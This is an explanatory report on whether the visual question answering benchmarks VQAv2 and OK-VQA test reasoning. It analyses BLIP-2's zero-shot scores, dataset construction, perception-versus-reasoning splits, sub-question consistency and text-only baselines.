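# Do VQAv2 and OK-VQA Test Reasoning? What Zero-Shot Scores on Visual Question Answering Show

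## The two benchmarks, the scores and the claim

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer program receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to answer in words. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions and reference answers that anyone can use to score a model. VQAv2 and OK-VQA are two of the best known. A typical VQAv2 item pairs a photograph of a table with the question "What color is the bowl?", and the answer is visible in the photograph. One OK-VQA item pairs a photograph of a teddy bear with a question about which American president is connected with the toy. The answer, Theodore Roosevelt, does not appear in the photograph, so a model has to recognise the toy and know where its name comes from.

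In January 2023 Salesforce released BLIP-2, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It scored 65.0% on VQAv2 and 45.9% on OK-VQA without training on either benchmark's questions. Researchers often treat scores like these as a sign that such models reason about images. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what it takes to answer the questions, and therefore on who wrote them and why.

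### Where the questions came from

VQAv2 descends from the dataset introduced in *VQA*, in which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) at Virginia Tech, Microsoft Research and Facebook AI Research proposed free-form, open-ended visual question answering. Image captioning was popular at the time, but programs could write passable captions from a coarse impression of the scene and statistics about which words tend to follow which. The group wanted a task closer to "AI-complete", meaning one that draws on knowledge from outside computer vision and still has a clear numerical measure of success.

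The photographs came from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of pictures that each show several objects in a natural setting. Paid crowd workers wrote the questions. Their instructions described a smart robot that could already recognise objects, scenes, colours and facial expressions, and told them to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any human looking at the picture could easily answer. The researchers also tried describing a toddler or an alien, but the robot version produced the most interesting questions. Three workers each wrote a question for every image, and ten others answered each question. Some of the questions do call for common sense, such as "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" Others, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", would be easy for the robot described in the instructions.

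The 2015 dataset also included 50,000 clip-art scenes, which Agrawal and colleagues added for researchers who wanted to study high-level reasoning without having to deal with recognising real images. VQAv2 builds on the dataset's photographs, which test recognition and reasoning together.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built VQAv2 because models were doing well on the original dataset while ignoring the pictures. They showed workers an existing question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. Most questions therefore come with two similar images and two different answers. The benchmark has about 1.1 million pairs of question and image, on roughly 200,000 COCO photographs. This design addressed visual grounding, the dependence of an answer on the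 relevant content of the image, but it did not make the questions require more inference, because they were reused from the original dataset.

Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), at Carnegie Mellon University, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, built *OK-VQA* because, they wrote, most questions in existing datasets concern counting, colours and other visual detection, and need little logical reasoning or outside knowledge. They again took random COCO photographs and asked crowd workers to write questions that would fool a smart robot, but this time the questions had to require knowledge from outside the picture. The workers produced 86,700 questions. Manual filtering for questions that really needed such knowledge left 34,921, and a further cut, mainly of questions whose answers came up too often, left 14,055. One of these is about a photograph of a church,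 and answering it requires knowing that Christian churches hold services on Sundays.

Marino and colleagues wrote that to answer a question, a model must learn what knowledge the question needs, determine how to look it up, and fit what it finds to the question. They had in mind programs that search an outside source such as Wikipedia. BLIP-2 has no such source, so it must rely on the knowledge already in its language model.

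### BLIP-2 and its scores

Training a large vision-language model from scratch takes a lot of computation. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of it by joining two existing models and leaving both frozen, so that training changes none of their parameters. One is an image encoder, which turns a picture into a long list of numerical features. The other is a large language model, which had never received an image. Li and colleagues trained only one substantial part, a small network called the Q-Former, which connects the two models and has 188 million parameters.

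The Q-Former condenses the encoder's features for any picture into 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, far less than the encoder produces. It does this with 32 "queries", learned vectors that extract information from the features. Training has two stages. In the first, the Q-Former learns from image-caption pairs by matching each image with its caption, telling true pairs from false ones and generating the caption from the image. In the second, a single added layer converts the 32 vectors into the language model's input format, and the Q-Former learns to produce vectors from which the language model can write suitable text. When BLIP-2 is asked a question, its language model receives the 32 vectors followed by the question.

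In the zero-shot setting the Q-Former does not receive the question (Li and colleagues add it only when they train the model further on VQA data). It therefore produces the same summary of the picture whatever the question is. Any combining of the summary and the question has to happen inside the language model, and so does any reasoning BLIP-2 does about images.

A zero-shot score is a model's score without training on the benchmark's own question-answer pairs, though the model may have been trained on the photographs. The table compares three versions of BLIP-2, all with the same image encoder, with Flamingo-80B, a much larger DeepMind model that *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) had presented the year before. "Test-dev" is the portion of the VQAv2 test set meant for routine experiments.

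| Model | Total parameters | VQAv2 test-dev | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-80B | 80 billion | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B | 7.8 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL | 4.1 billion | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL | 12.1 billion | 65.0 | 45.9 |

BLIP-2's headline result was an 8.7-point lead over Flamingo-80B on VQAv2, with a fraction of the parameters. The comparison is imperfect because Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompt contained two text-only examples from the task. Alayrac and colleagues had also used both benchmarks while choosing Flamingo's design, which they warn may bias its scores.

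On OK-VQA the order reverses, and Flamingo-80B leads by 4.7 points. Li and colleagues guess that this is because OK-VQA depends more on knowledge of the world than on visual understanding, and Flamingo's 70-billion-parameter language model stores more of that knowledge than BLIP-2's 11-billion-parameter one. That seems plausible, but it explains the gap by stored facts and doesn't involve reasoning.

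In the middle rows of the table, replacing the language model OPT-6.7B with the smaller FlanT5-XL raises the VQAv2 score by 10.4 points, with the image encoder unchanged. Replacing a weaker image encoder with the stronger one, while keeping FlanT5-XL, adds only 0.7 points. FlanT5, unlike OPT, was trained to follow written instructions, and Li and colleagues also prompted it for a "short answer", while the OPT prompt had just "answer". The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the ten points come from better inference or from a model that is better at giving the one-word replies the benchmark expects.

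These figures are from 2023. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, a paper from October 2026, compares three newer models of seven or eight billion parameters on OK-VQA. Their zero-shot scores are 54.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 45.2 for Idefics3-8B and 19.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. InternVL3.5's score is surprisingly low for a model so much newer than BLIP-2. With four worked examples in the prompt, it rises to 47.4, while the Qwen model's score falls to 43.0. InternVL3.5 probably learned from the examples what kind of answer earns credit, since four are hardly enough to teach it to reason.

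### How the scores came to stand for reasoning

Li and colleagues print conversations with BLIP-2 about pictures as examples of emerging capabilities, under labels that include visual knowledge reasoning and visual commonsense reasoning. They state in the caption that the examples are selected. The VQA scores follow as the quantitative evaluation in the same part of the paper, and a reader can easily take them as confirmation of the labels, although Li and colleagues never write that 65.0% measures reasoning. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they list inaccurate knowledge and "activating the incorrect reasoning path" among the causes of bad output.

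Other papers make the link explicitly. *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with *BLIP-2*, called visual question answering "a hallmark of vision and language reasoning". Papers from 2026 still make the link. *MCD* lists commonsense reasoning among the skills VQAv2 covers, along with object recognition, attributes and counting. *From Pixels to Prompts*, an overview of the field, describes VQAv2 as a standard benchmark for fine-grained vision-language reasoning because its answers are single words or short phrases from a restricted vocabulary. Such answers are easy to mark, but their format has no obvious bearing on reasoning.

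Those who treat OK-VQA scores as evidence of reasoning usually do so because the questions are meant to require outside knowledge. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes the benchmark as designed so that every question needs something from beyond the image. If so, a correct answer seems to prove that the model found the knowledge and applied it. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) object to this step in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*. They write that common practice in knowledge-based VQA implicitly treats a correct answer as a proxy for reasoning grounded in knowledge.

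### Perception, reasoning and anomalies

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the most useful definition of reasoning for this report. It defines a perception question as one a model can answer by detecting what is in the image, its properties or its position relative to other things, or by reading text, recognising a simple activity or counting. Such a question, for example "What is next to the table?", must need no more than one step of reasoning and no general knowledge beyond what the picture shows. Every other question is a reasoning question, which requires combining perception with prior knowledge, further inference or both. Examples are "Is this a home or a hotel?" and "Are the giraffes in their natural habitat?"

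Perception questions can be harder than reasoning questions. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square object. This is perception by their definition, but it is arguably harder than judging whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, which counts as reasoning. Their definition of reasoning also includes both recalling facts, such as that teddy bears are named after Roosevelt, and making inferences, such as working out from several clues that a room is still under construction. This matters little for VQAv2 but a lot for OK-VQA, because a benchmark made of questions like the one about Roosevelt could be mostly a test of memory.

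An anomaly is something in an image that conflicts with what is normally true of the world. In *CAVE*, Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) distinguish anomalies from things that are only rare, because an anomaly disrupts an established pattern or expectation. A chair bolted to the ceiling is an anomaly, but a rare breed of dog on a lead is just unusual. Anomalies are useful for checking claims about reasoning because the answer that is usually right is wrong for that image. Neither VQAv2 nor OK-VQA was designed to collect them.

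### Three claims in one criticism

The usual criticism, that these benchmarks "don't really test reasoning", runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

- Few of the questions require reasoning. Sorting the questions can test this, with no model involved at all. Selvaraju and colleagues put the share of likely reasoning questions in the VQA dataset at 18%.
- A model can get the right answer to a reasoning question without reasoning. Testing this takes experiments on models, such as withholding the image or asking a follow-up. In one case that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, a model correctly answers that a banana is ripe enough to eat, and then, asked about the colour of the same yellow bananas, answers green.
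- The marking rule and the single average hide the difference. This is a claim about arithmetic and string matching, and it could hold even if the questions were excellent.

BLIP-2's score illustrates the last of these. If 18% of VQAv2 questions need reasoning, a model could reach BLIP-2's 65.0% overall by failing all of them and scoring about 79% on the perception questions, or by answering all of them correctly and scoring about 57% on perception. BLIP-2 is probably at neither extreme, but the published average is compatible with both.

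The benchmarks also have a defence. Their questions are open-ended, so a model can't pick from a short list of options, and people wrote them, whereas some earlier datasets used templates. People also can't answer most of the questions without recognising the scene. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on the 2015 questions. People who saw only the question scored 40.81%, and people who also saw the image scored 83.30%. The gap was wider, 21.22% against 72.67%, on questions whose answer wasn't yes, no or a number. On a subset of the questions, people who saw a written caption instead of the image scored only 57.47%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the questions typically require "complex reasoning" even though their answers look simple.

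Their figures are good evidence that the image matters, at least to people. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the pizza question also can't be answered without seeing the pizza, and answering it takes only counting. A defender can reply that the line between seeing and reasoning isn't sharp, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their own division simplifies a continuous and complex reality. Telling that a man in the water is surfing and not drowning takes some knowledge of the world as well as eyesight, though their definition would count it as perception.

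## How much of VQAv2 asks for reasoning

Selvaraju and colleagues arrived at their 18% by applying handwritten text rules to VQAv2 rather than reading it question by question. They wrote the rules after noticing that most perception questions follow a limited number of patterns. Each rule is based only on a question's wording: how it begins, which words it contains or lacks, and sometimes how long it is. Every question that matches a rule counts as perception, and the 18% is what remains.

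### Sorting questions by their wording

These six rules removed the most questions.

| Pattern | Questions removed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "How many" | 48,656 | 11.0% |
| Contains "color" | 47,956 | 10.8% |
| Begins with "What is the" | 40,988 | 9.2% |
| Begins with "What", contains "on" | 29,031 | 6.5% |
| Begins with "What", contains "in" | 21,876 | 4.9% |
| Begins with "Is there" | 16,494 | 3.7% |

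The shares imply a total of about 444,000 questions, the size of VQAv2's training set. Adding the shares together would count some questions twice, because a question like "What color is the bowl on the table?" matches more than one rule. The narrower rules often have exceptions. For example, a three-word question beginning "Are these" counts as perception unless it contains a word such as "homemade", "healthy" or "domesticated".

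The broadest rules have no exceptions, so they classify some questions as perception even though answering them takes more than eyesight. Agrawal and colleagues asked crowd workers how old a person must be to answer each of 10,000 questions from the original dataset. Most workers said it would take an adult to answer questions such as "How many calories are in this pizza?", "What type of architecture is this?" and "What is the make and model of this vehicle?" The rules would classify all three as perception because of their opening words. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their selection isn't exhaustive, but they don't estimate how many reasoning questions it misses.

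They did check for the opposite mistake, using trained crowd workers. The workers studied definitions and worked examples, then had to sort at least five of six test questions correctly. Of the 540 who passed, the researchers kept 144 after a further trial. In 89.25% of cases, at least two of three workers agreed that a leftover question needed reasoning, which would lower the 18% to about 16%.

The final reasoning split, which Selvaraju and colleagues use for testing, is smaller still, at about 13% of the dataset. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from a filter unrelated to reasoning. They removed questions on which people disagreed about the answer, keeping a yes/no question only if eight of its ten annotators gave the same answer, and any other question only if five did. This makes the test cleaner, but an ambiguous question can need as much reasoning as a clear one. The 18% is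 therefore a better estimate than the 13% of how much of VQAv2 requires reasoning.

Agrawal and colleagues also asked ten workers per question whether it required common sense. The estimate depends heavily on the cutoff, with 47.43% of questions qualifying if at least three workers must say yes and 18.14% if at least six must. The second figure probably matches the later 18% by coincidence, since it is based on workers' opinions about common sense, while the later figure counts the questions left over after a set of text rules was applied. In the age study, workers thought a child of eight or younger could answer 55% of the questions, but some questions a child can answer, such as whether a banana is ripe, may still require common sense.

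By these figures, VQAv2 does not mainly test reasoning, unless three votes out of ten are enough to count a question as requiring it. A later dataset paper, *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022), similarly lists limited need for reasoning as a common fault of VQA datasets.

### Where perception ends

The 18% also depends on treating counting and spatial relations as perception. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work classed spatial relations as reasoning, because answering a question about them means combining several simpler acts of recognition. They classed them as perception instead because they wanted to separate seeing from other kinds of knowledge and inference.

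In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) use the term "visual reasoning" for answering questions that require no knowledge of the world. The benchmark shows computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asks only about their shape, colour, size, material, position and number. Each question comes with a small program that lists the steps to its answer. An example program in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* selects the red objects, finds what is to the left of them and counts the result.

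Hudson and Manning (2019) did something similar with real photographs in *GQA*, generating 22 million questions that also come with programs. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) lists recognising objects and their attributes among the reasoning skills that GQA measures. By that standard, nearly every question in VQAv2 tests reasoning, so the term is too broad to separate reasoning questions from others.

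The definition that Selvaraju and colleagues use also conflicts with one of their own examples. It allows a perception question at most one step of reasoning, yet they count as perception a question asking how many round yellow objects are to the right of the smallest square. Answering it requires finding the smallest square, looking to its right, picking out the objects that are both round and yellow, and counting them. CLEVR's programs have the same form. The text rules don't resolve the conflict, because they remove any question that begins with "How many".

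Counting every "How many" question as reasoning would raise the share of reasoning questions from 18% to 29%. Also adding every "What" question that contains "on" or "in", a crude stand-in for spatial questions, would raise it to 40% at most. But a typical VQAv2 counting question, such as "How many zebras are there?", takes only one step, so the share of questions that need a chain of steps in CLEVR's sense is probably much lower than 40%.

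Some evidence suggests that counting and spatial relations belong in different categories. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that generates and answers sub-questions before giving its final answer. On 500 questions from A-OKVQA, this improved results on counting (by 50%) but worsened them on spatial relations (by 13.3%) and colour (by 37.5%). If a question needs reasoning when intermediate steps help, then counting is reasoning and spatial relations are perception. This classification differs from both Selvaraju and colleagues' and CLEVR's. Some of these categories may contain only a few questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

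Models can also pass or fail questions labeled as reasoning for reasons unrelated to their reasoning ability. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) examines abstract visual puzzles that researchers use to test reasoning, and traces about 80% of the models' failures to misidentified objects.

Selvaraju and colleagues' distinction is the more useful one for claims about context and anomalies. Detecting that something is out of place requires knowledge of what is normal, which a model doesn't need in order to count zebras perfectly.

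### What a score of 65% leaves open

The two extremes given earlier for BLIP-2's score, with no reasoning question right or all of them right, come from a simple equation. If 18% of the questions need reasoning, *r* is the accuracy on those and *p* the accuracy on the rest, then

0.18 × *r* + 0.82 × *p* = 65%.

*p* is 79% if the model gets every reasoning question wrong and 57% if it gets every one right. Both are believable scores for a 2023 model, so the total is compatible with any reasoning accuracy. A model that improves by ten points on reasoning questions also gains only 1.8 points overall. If the share of reasoning questions is 13%, the total is even less informative. If it is 47%, a generous estimate, even a model with perfect perception would need to answer about 26% of the reasoning questions correctly to reach the same total.

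This is an illustration, not a measurement of BLIP-2, because the 18% comes from the training questions and BLIP-2's 65.0% comes from the test set. The 18% also leaves out an unknown number of reasoning questions.

Models score surprisingly high when tested directly on the reasoning split. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Pythia, the model that won the 2018 VQA challenge. It scored 64.95% overall, almost the same as BLIP-2, and 69.61% on the reasoning questions. In *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) tested the largest version of BLIP-2 on about 22,000 questions from the split, and it scored 79.1%. With that figure, the equation gives BLIP-2 an accuracy of about 62% on all other questions.

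Both models probably score higher on the reasoning split than on perception questions because of the split's make-up, not because they are better at reasoning. The split contains no questions on which people disagreed much, and such questions earn less credit because VQAv2 marks an answer by how many annotators wrote it. The scores that Khan and colleagues report for each type of answer are consistent with their overall average only if nearly four in five of the split's questions are yes/no, compared with 38% in the 2015 dataset. The "How many" rule removed almost all the numerical questions.

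Khan and colleagues also gave the questions, without the images, to the language model inside BLIP-2, and it scored 63.8% on the split. Yes/no questions are easier to get right by chance or by giving the usual answer, and the image raised accuracy on them only from 71.9% to 81.9%. On questions with other non-numerical answers, it raised accuracy from 34.3% to 70.1%. BLIP-2's 79.1% is a real result on questions that call for reasoning, but a model can get much of that score without seeing the image.

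### Checking the facts behind an answer

Selvaraju and colleagues tested more directly whether a right answer comes from the right facts. They asked their trained workers to write sub-questions, which are perception questions a person would need to answer in order to answer the main question. For "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", one sub-question is "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" For "Is the airplane taking off or landing?", one is "Are the wheels out?" Three workers wrote sub-questions for each main question, and the resulting dataset, VQA-introspect, contains about 238,000 sub-questions.

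The sub-questions and their answers contain most of the information a person needs to answer the main question. When three workers saw only these, without the image, at least two answered correctly in 89.3% of cases. With neither the image nor the sub-questions, at least two did so in 52% of cases.

The data are noisy, though. In the random sample that Selvaraju and colleagues print, one question, "What color is the cat?", has the recorded answer "Yes". *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which reuses the dataset for training, reports having to filter out many repetitive sub-questions.

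Each pair of main question and sub-question has four possible outcomes. The table illustrates each outcome with a picture of ripe yellow bananas and gives the share of pairs with that outcome when Selvaraju and colleagues tested Pythia.

| Main question | Sub-question | Answers in the banana example | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Ripe, yellow | 50.05% |
| Right | Wrong | Ripe, green | 19.73% |
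| Wrong | Right | Not ripe, yellow | 17.40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not ripe, green | 12.83% |

"Not ripe, yellow" is the clearest failure of reasoning, because the model gets the color right and still draws the wrong conclusion. "Not ripe, green" is an error of perception and isn't evidence about reasoning, since a green banana would be unripe. Good reasoning would produce "ripe, yellow", but the model could also get each answer right independently.

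The "ripe, green" case, in which the model gets the main question right but the sub-question wrong, is suspicious. It makes up 19.73% of all pairs and 28.27% of the pairs in which the main answer was right. In 9.02% of the cases where Pythia answered the main question correctly, it got every sub-question wrong. A model that takes the bananas to be green can't have worked out from their colour that they are ripe. It may have learned that the answer to questions about ripeness is usually yes, which would be a language prior (a regularity that makes an answer likely from the wording alone).

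The mismatch doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. The model might have based its answer about ripeness on black spots on the skin, which the sub-question doesn't mention. It might detect the colour correctly but fail to connect it with the word "yellow". The recorded answer might also be wrong, as with the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues raise the first two explanations but still think a shortcut or a lucky guess is more likely.

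The 28.27% also needs a baseline. Pythia gets about a third of all sub-questions wrong, so we would expect many mismatches even if its reasoning were sound. Main-question accuracy is more informative. Pythia gets the main question right 74% of the time when it gets the sub-question right, and 61% of the time when it gets the sub-question wrong. If its main answers depended on these facts, the gap should be larger than 13 or 14 points. Noise in the data would shrink the gap somewhat, but Pythia's answers still seem only loosely connected to the facts that should support them.

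Selvaraju and colleagues then tried to strengthen the link between main questions and sub-questions. They trained Pythia further on the sub-questions and rewarded it for attending to the same parts of the image when answering a main question and its sub-question. Consistency, the share of correct main answers that come with a correct sub-answer, rose from 71.73% to 76.84%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 64.95% to 64.73%, so the VQA score did not reflect the gain in consistency.

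Most of the gain in consistency may just come from models learning better which answers are common, though they present it as progress towards better-grounded reasoning. They made a balanced version of the sub-questions to stop models from gaining consistency by exploiting biases, and on that version the score rose only from 75.67% to 75.76%.

With BLIP-2, Khan and colleagues instead tested whether the model can use a fact stated in words. They put a human-written sub-question and its correct answer before the main question, and accuracy rose from 79.1% to 89.8%. When they scrambled the words of the same sub-questions and answers, accuracy was 86.0%, and when they left out the answers, it was 84.1%. They take the drop after scrambling as evidence that the model isn't merely exploiting word statistics. That is fair, but well over half of the gain remained after scrambling. Their prompts with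 sub-questions also began with a worked example that the plain prompt lacked, which could account for some of the gain.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published consistency scores on VQA-introspect for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest result is in *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which reports accuracy on about 2,200 of the dataset's main questions. A system built on InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, scored 85.08% without help and 91.67% when given all the human-written sub-questions and answers. The added facts helped the system, but these scores don't show whether it could have found them in the image.

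Tests on other kinds of image do compare what a model says is in the picture with the answer it gives. For *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) collected 150 diagram puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests and read the explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for its answers. Claude solved only 41% of the puzzles, and 29% of those correct answers, or about 18, came with an error about what was in the picture. The similarity to Pythia's 28.27% is a coincidence, and the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 29% comes from so few answers and an error in a written explanation isn't the same as a wrong answer to a separate question.

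Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, studied the opposite mismatch, where the facts are right but the answer is wrong. They tested five open models on chart questions, such as the sum of two bars, in three ways: reading off the values, calculating the answer from the correct values without the chart, and answering directly from the chart. On questions where a model could do both the reading and the calculation separately, it still failed to answer directly 20.5% to 38.2% of the time. On CLEVR scenes, the two models they tested failed more than half the time.

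This is better evidence than Pythia's 17.40%, because Wang and colleagues verified that the facts were enough and that the model could do the calculation. But it may not apply to ordinary benchmark questions. They generated most of their questions automatically, and on 443 questions that people had written, one model failed this way only 20 times and another only 11 times.

It also depends on making the model answer at once. After Wang and colleagues trained the models to write down the facts first, more than 90% of the chart failures disappeared. The "ripe, green" mismatch also became rare on charts, where 2.7% to 6.3% of correct answers came with wrong facts. On a harder mixture of tasks, the share was 6.9% to 18.2%.

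In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about ordinary photographs from COCO. One question was "What color is the car?" for pictures with several cars of different colours. The models named a single colour, or the equivalent for other questions, at least 95.8% of the time. When told to list the candidates before answering, they still chose one in 10% (Gemini) to 85% (Mistral Small 3.2) of cases, often straight after listing several.

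Dai and colleagues call this a failure to act on evidence the model has already perceived. The models could equally be following a convention for answering short questions. On VQAv2, where the expected answer is a word or two, naming one colour is sensible. When Dai and colleagues told the models to inspect the candidates, judge whether the question picked out just one, and only then decide, four of the five handled the ambiguity correctly in 87% to 91% of cases. This suggests that the models had the ability but the plain question didn't prompt them to use it.

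## Answering VQAv2 from the question alone

BLIP-2's language model did well without images on the reasoning split, but that split consists mostly of yes/no questions, so the result doesn't carry over to VQAv2 as a whole. Researchers usually measure guessing with a text-only baseline, the score a model gets from the question without the image. These baselines were so high on the first VQA dataset that Goyal and colleagues rebuilt it.

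### Priors in the first dataset

In the 2015 dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". In the most extreme case that Goyal and colleagues give, a program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question, scores 87% on those questions.

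Part of the skew arises because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the picture had one. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time.

A model can learn these regularities from the training questions. Agrawal and colleagues trained one to predict answers from the question alone, and it scored 50.39%. Their best model with images scored 57.75%, about seven points higher. Images added about two points on yes/no questions, raising the score from 78.41% to 80.50%. They helped much more on questions whose answer wasn't yes, no or a number, where the score rose from 30.03% to 43.08%.

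The text-only model also scored almost ten points higher than people guessing without the image, who scored 40.81%. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found a similar gap on another dataset, DAQUAR, where a text-only model scored 17.15% and people scored 7.86%. The paper describes many of the model's guesses as resembling common sense. The people also had common sense but had not practised on thousands of the dataset's own questions, so the model's advantage probably came from learning which answers the dataset favours.

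### How VQAv2 pairs its images

To weaken these priors, Goyal and colleagues gave most questions a second, similar photograph with a different answer. Workers chose it from the 24 photographs closest to the original, based on lists of numbers that VGGNet, an image-recognition network, produced for each photograph. The workers first had to pass a test on when a question makes sense for a photograph. For example, "What is the woman doing?" requires a picture that shows a woman. Ten other workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the new reference answer.

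A text-only model receives the same input for both photographs, so it gives the same answer twice. If the correct answers differ, it must get at least one wrong.

To achieve this, the balancing had to even out P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, and not just P(A), the distribution of answers overall. If "yes" and "no" were equally common only across the whole dataset, a model could still learn that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes" and that "Is the man standing" usually goes with "no". Goyal and colleagues report that entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, rose by 56% on average across question types.

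The pairing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the original questions, so about 12% of the items in VQAv2 have no partner. For about 9% of questions, the ten new annotators settled on the same answer as before. A text-only program that knew the best answer to every question could get all the unpaired items right, along with both items in each pair whose answers matched and one item in every other pair. It would score about 60%, and a bit more with partial credit for answers that only some annotators gave. No real model could know all of this from the question, but the design still allows text-only scores well above zero.

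### What the balancing changed

Goyal and colleagues tested a text-only model and three models that also take images as input. The simplest of the three adds an image input to the text-only model, and the strongest, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA challenge. Because VQAv2 has about twice as much training data as the original dataset, they also trained each model on a VQAv2 subset the size of the original training set. The table gives accuracy on each dataset's validation questions.

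| Model | Original dataset | VQAv2, trained on all of it | VQAv2, trained on an equal amount of VQAv2 | VQAv2, trained on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Text-only | 48.21 | 43.01 | 41.47 | 41.40 |
| Same design with images | 54.40 | 51.62 | 49.23 | 47.56 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 54.57 | 51.88 | 50.31 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 59.14 | 56.08 | 54.22 |

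The text-only model scored 48.21% on the original dataset and 43.01% on VQAv2, a fairly small drop for a redesign that doubled the size of the dataset. Its VQAv2 score was still almost three quarters of MCB's 59.14%.

Comparing the two models that share a design gives the clearest measure of how much the image helped. Adding the image raised the score by 6.2 points on the original dataset and by 7.8 points on VQAv2 with the same amount of training data. Balancing the dataset therefore increased the image's benefit to this model by only 1.6 points. MCB gained more from its images, partly because it had a better image network.

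The models trained on the original dataset all lost more than six points when tested on VQAv2, and MCB lost most on yes/no questions, where it fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Goyal and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models had been exploiting priors. MCB's large drop on yes/no questions fits that explanation, because a model that tends to answer "yes" would lose the most accuracy there.

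The pairs also allow a stricter test, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for both photographs. HieCoAtt, after training on VQAv2, passed this test on 17.7% of pairs. A model that got about half of the items right, independently within each pair, would pass on about a quarter of them. HieCoAtt did worse because it gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, although nearly all pairs have two different correct answers. An ordinary VQAv2 score, including BLIP-2's 65.0%, is an average over single items, so it doesn't show how often a model repeats its answer within a pair.

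Priors survived the balancing for two reasons. First, the answers are still uneven. "Baseball" and "tennis" are still the most common answers to "What sport" questions, though other sports appear more often than before, and a program that always answers "yes" scores 61.20% on the yes/no questions of the test set. Second, the answers are uneven in the same way in the training and test sets. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) point out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that what a model learns about common answers in training therefore still helps it in the test. Giving the most common training answer for each type of question scores 32.06% on VQAv2, only three points less than on the original dataset.

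Later models did make much more use of the image. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, examined LXMERT, a model trained on VQAv2, by removing everything in its answers that depended on the combination of question and image. They ran it on samples of 500 items, pairing every question with every image, including the mismatched ones. If *f*(*t*, *v*) is the score the model gives a possible answer for question *t* and image *v*, they replaced it with

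(average of *f* for question *t* over all images) + (average of *f* for image *v* over all questions) − (overall average of *f*).

This is the closest approximation to LXMERT in which the question and the image contribute separately. It can favour colour answers for colour questions and "skiing" for snowy pictures, but it can't use the question to determine what to look for in the image. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, close to that of text-only models.

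So 30 of LXMERT's 70 points depended on relating the question to the image, which is the best evidence that VQAv2 tests a combination of the two. But it is little evidence of reasoning, because even "What color is the bowl?" requires a model to use the question to find the right part of the picture, and the model then only has to perceive the color.

### A test set with different habits

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built VQA-CP ("VQA under Changing Priors") to address the second reason. They grouped VQAv2's training and validation questions by question type, meaning the first few words, and by correct answer. For example, questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. They then put each whole group into either a new training set or a new test set. As a result, an answer that is common for a type of question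 in training is rare or absent for that type in the test.

They also tried to limit the number of new concepts in the test. About 99% of the words in the test questions, excluding words like "the", also occur in training. A model may therefore learn what black things look like from other questions without ever learning that "black" is a good answer to questions that begin "What color is the".

Every model tested did much worse on VQA-CP than on ordinary VQAv2. The table compares scores on the ordinary VQAv2 validation set with scores on the VQA-CP test set. For each score, the model was trained on the matching training set.

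| Model | VQAv2 | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Text-only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

MCB's 23-point fall combines two effects, since a learned habit raises its score on VQAv2 and lowers it on VQA-CP. The fall therefore doesn't show how many points of its VQAv2 score came from guessing. On yes/no questions MCB dropped from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than a coin toss. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, it dropped only from 51.76% to 40.57%, so it seems to have relied far more on the picture there.

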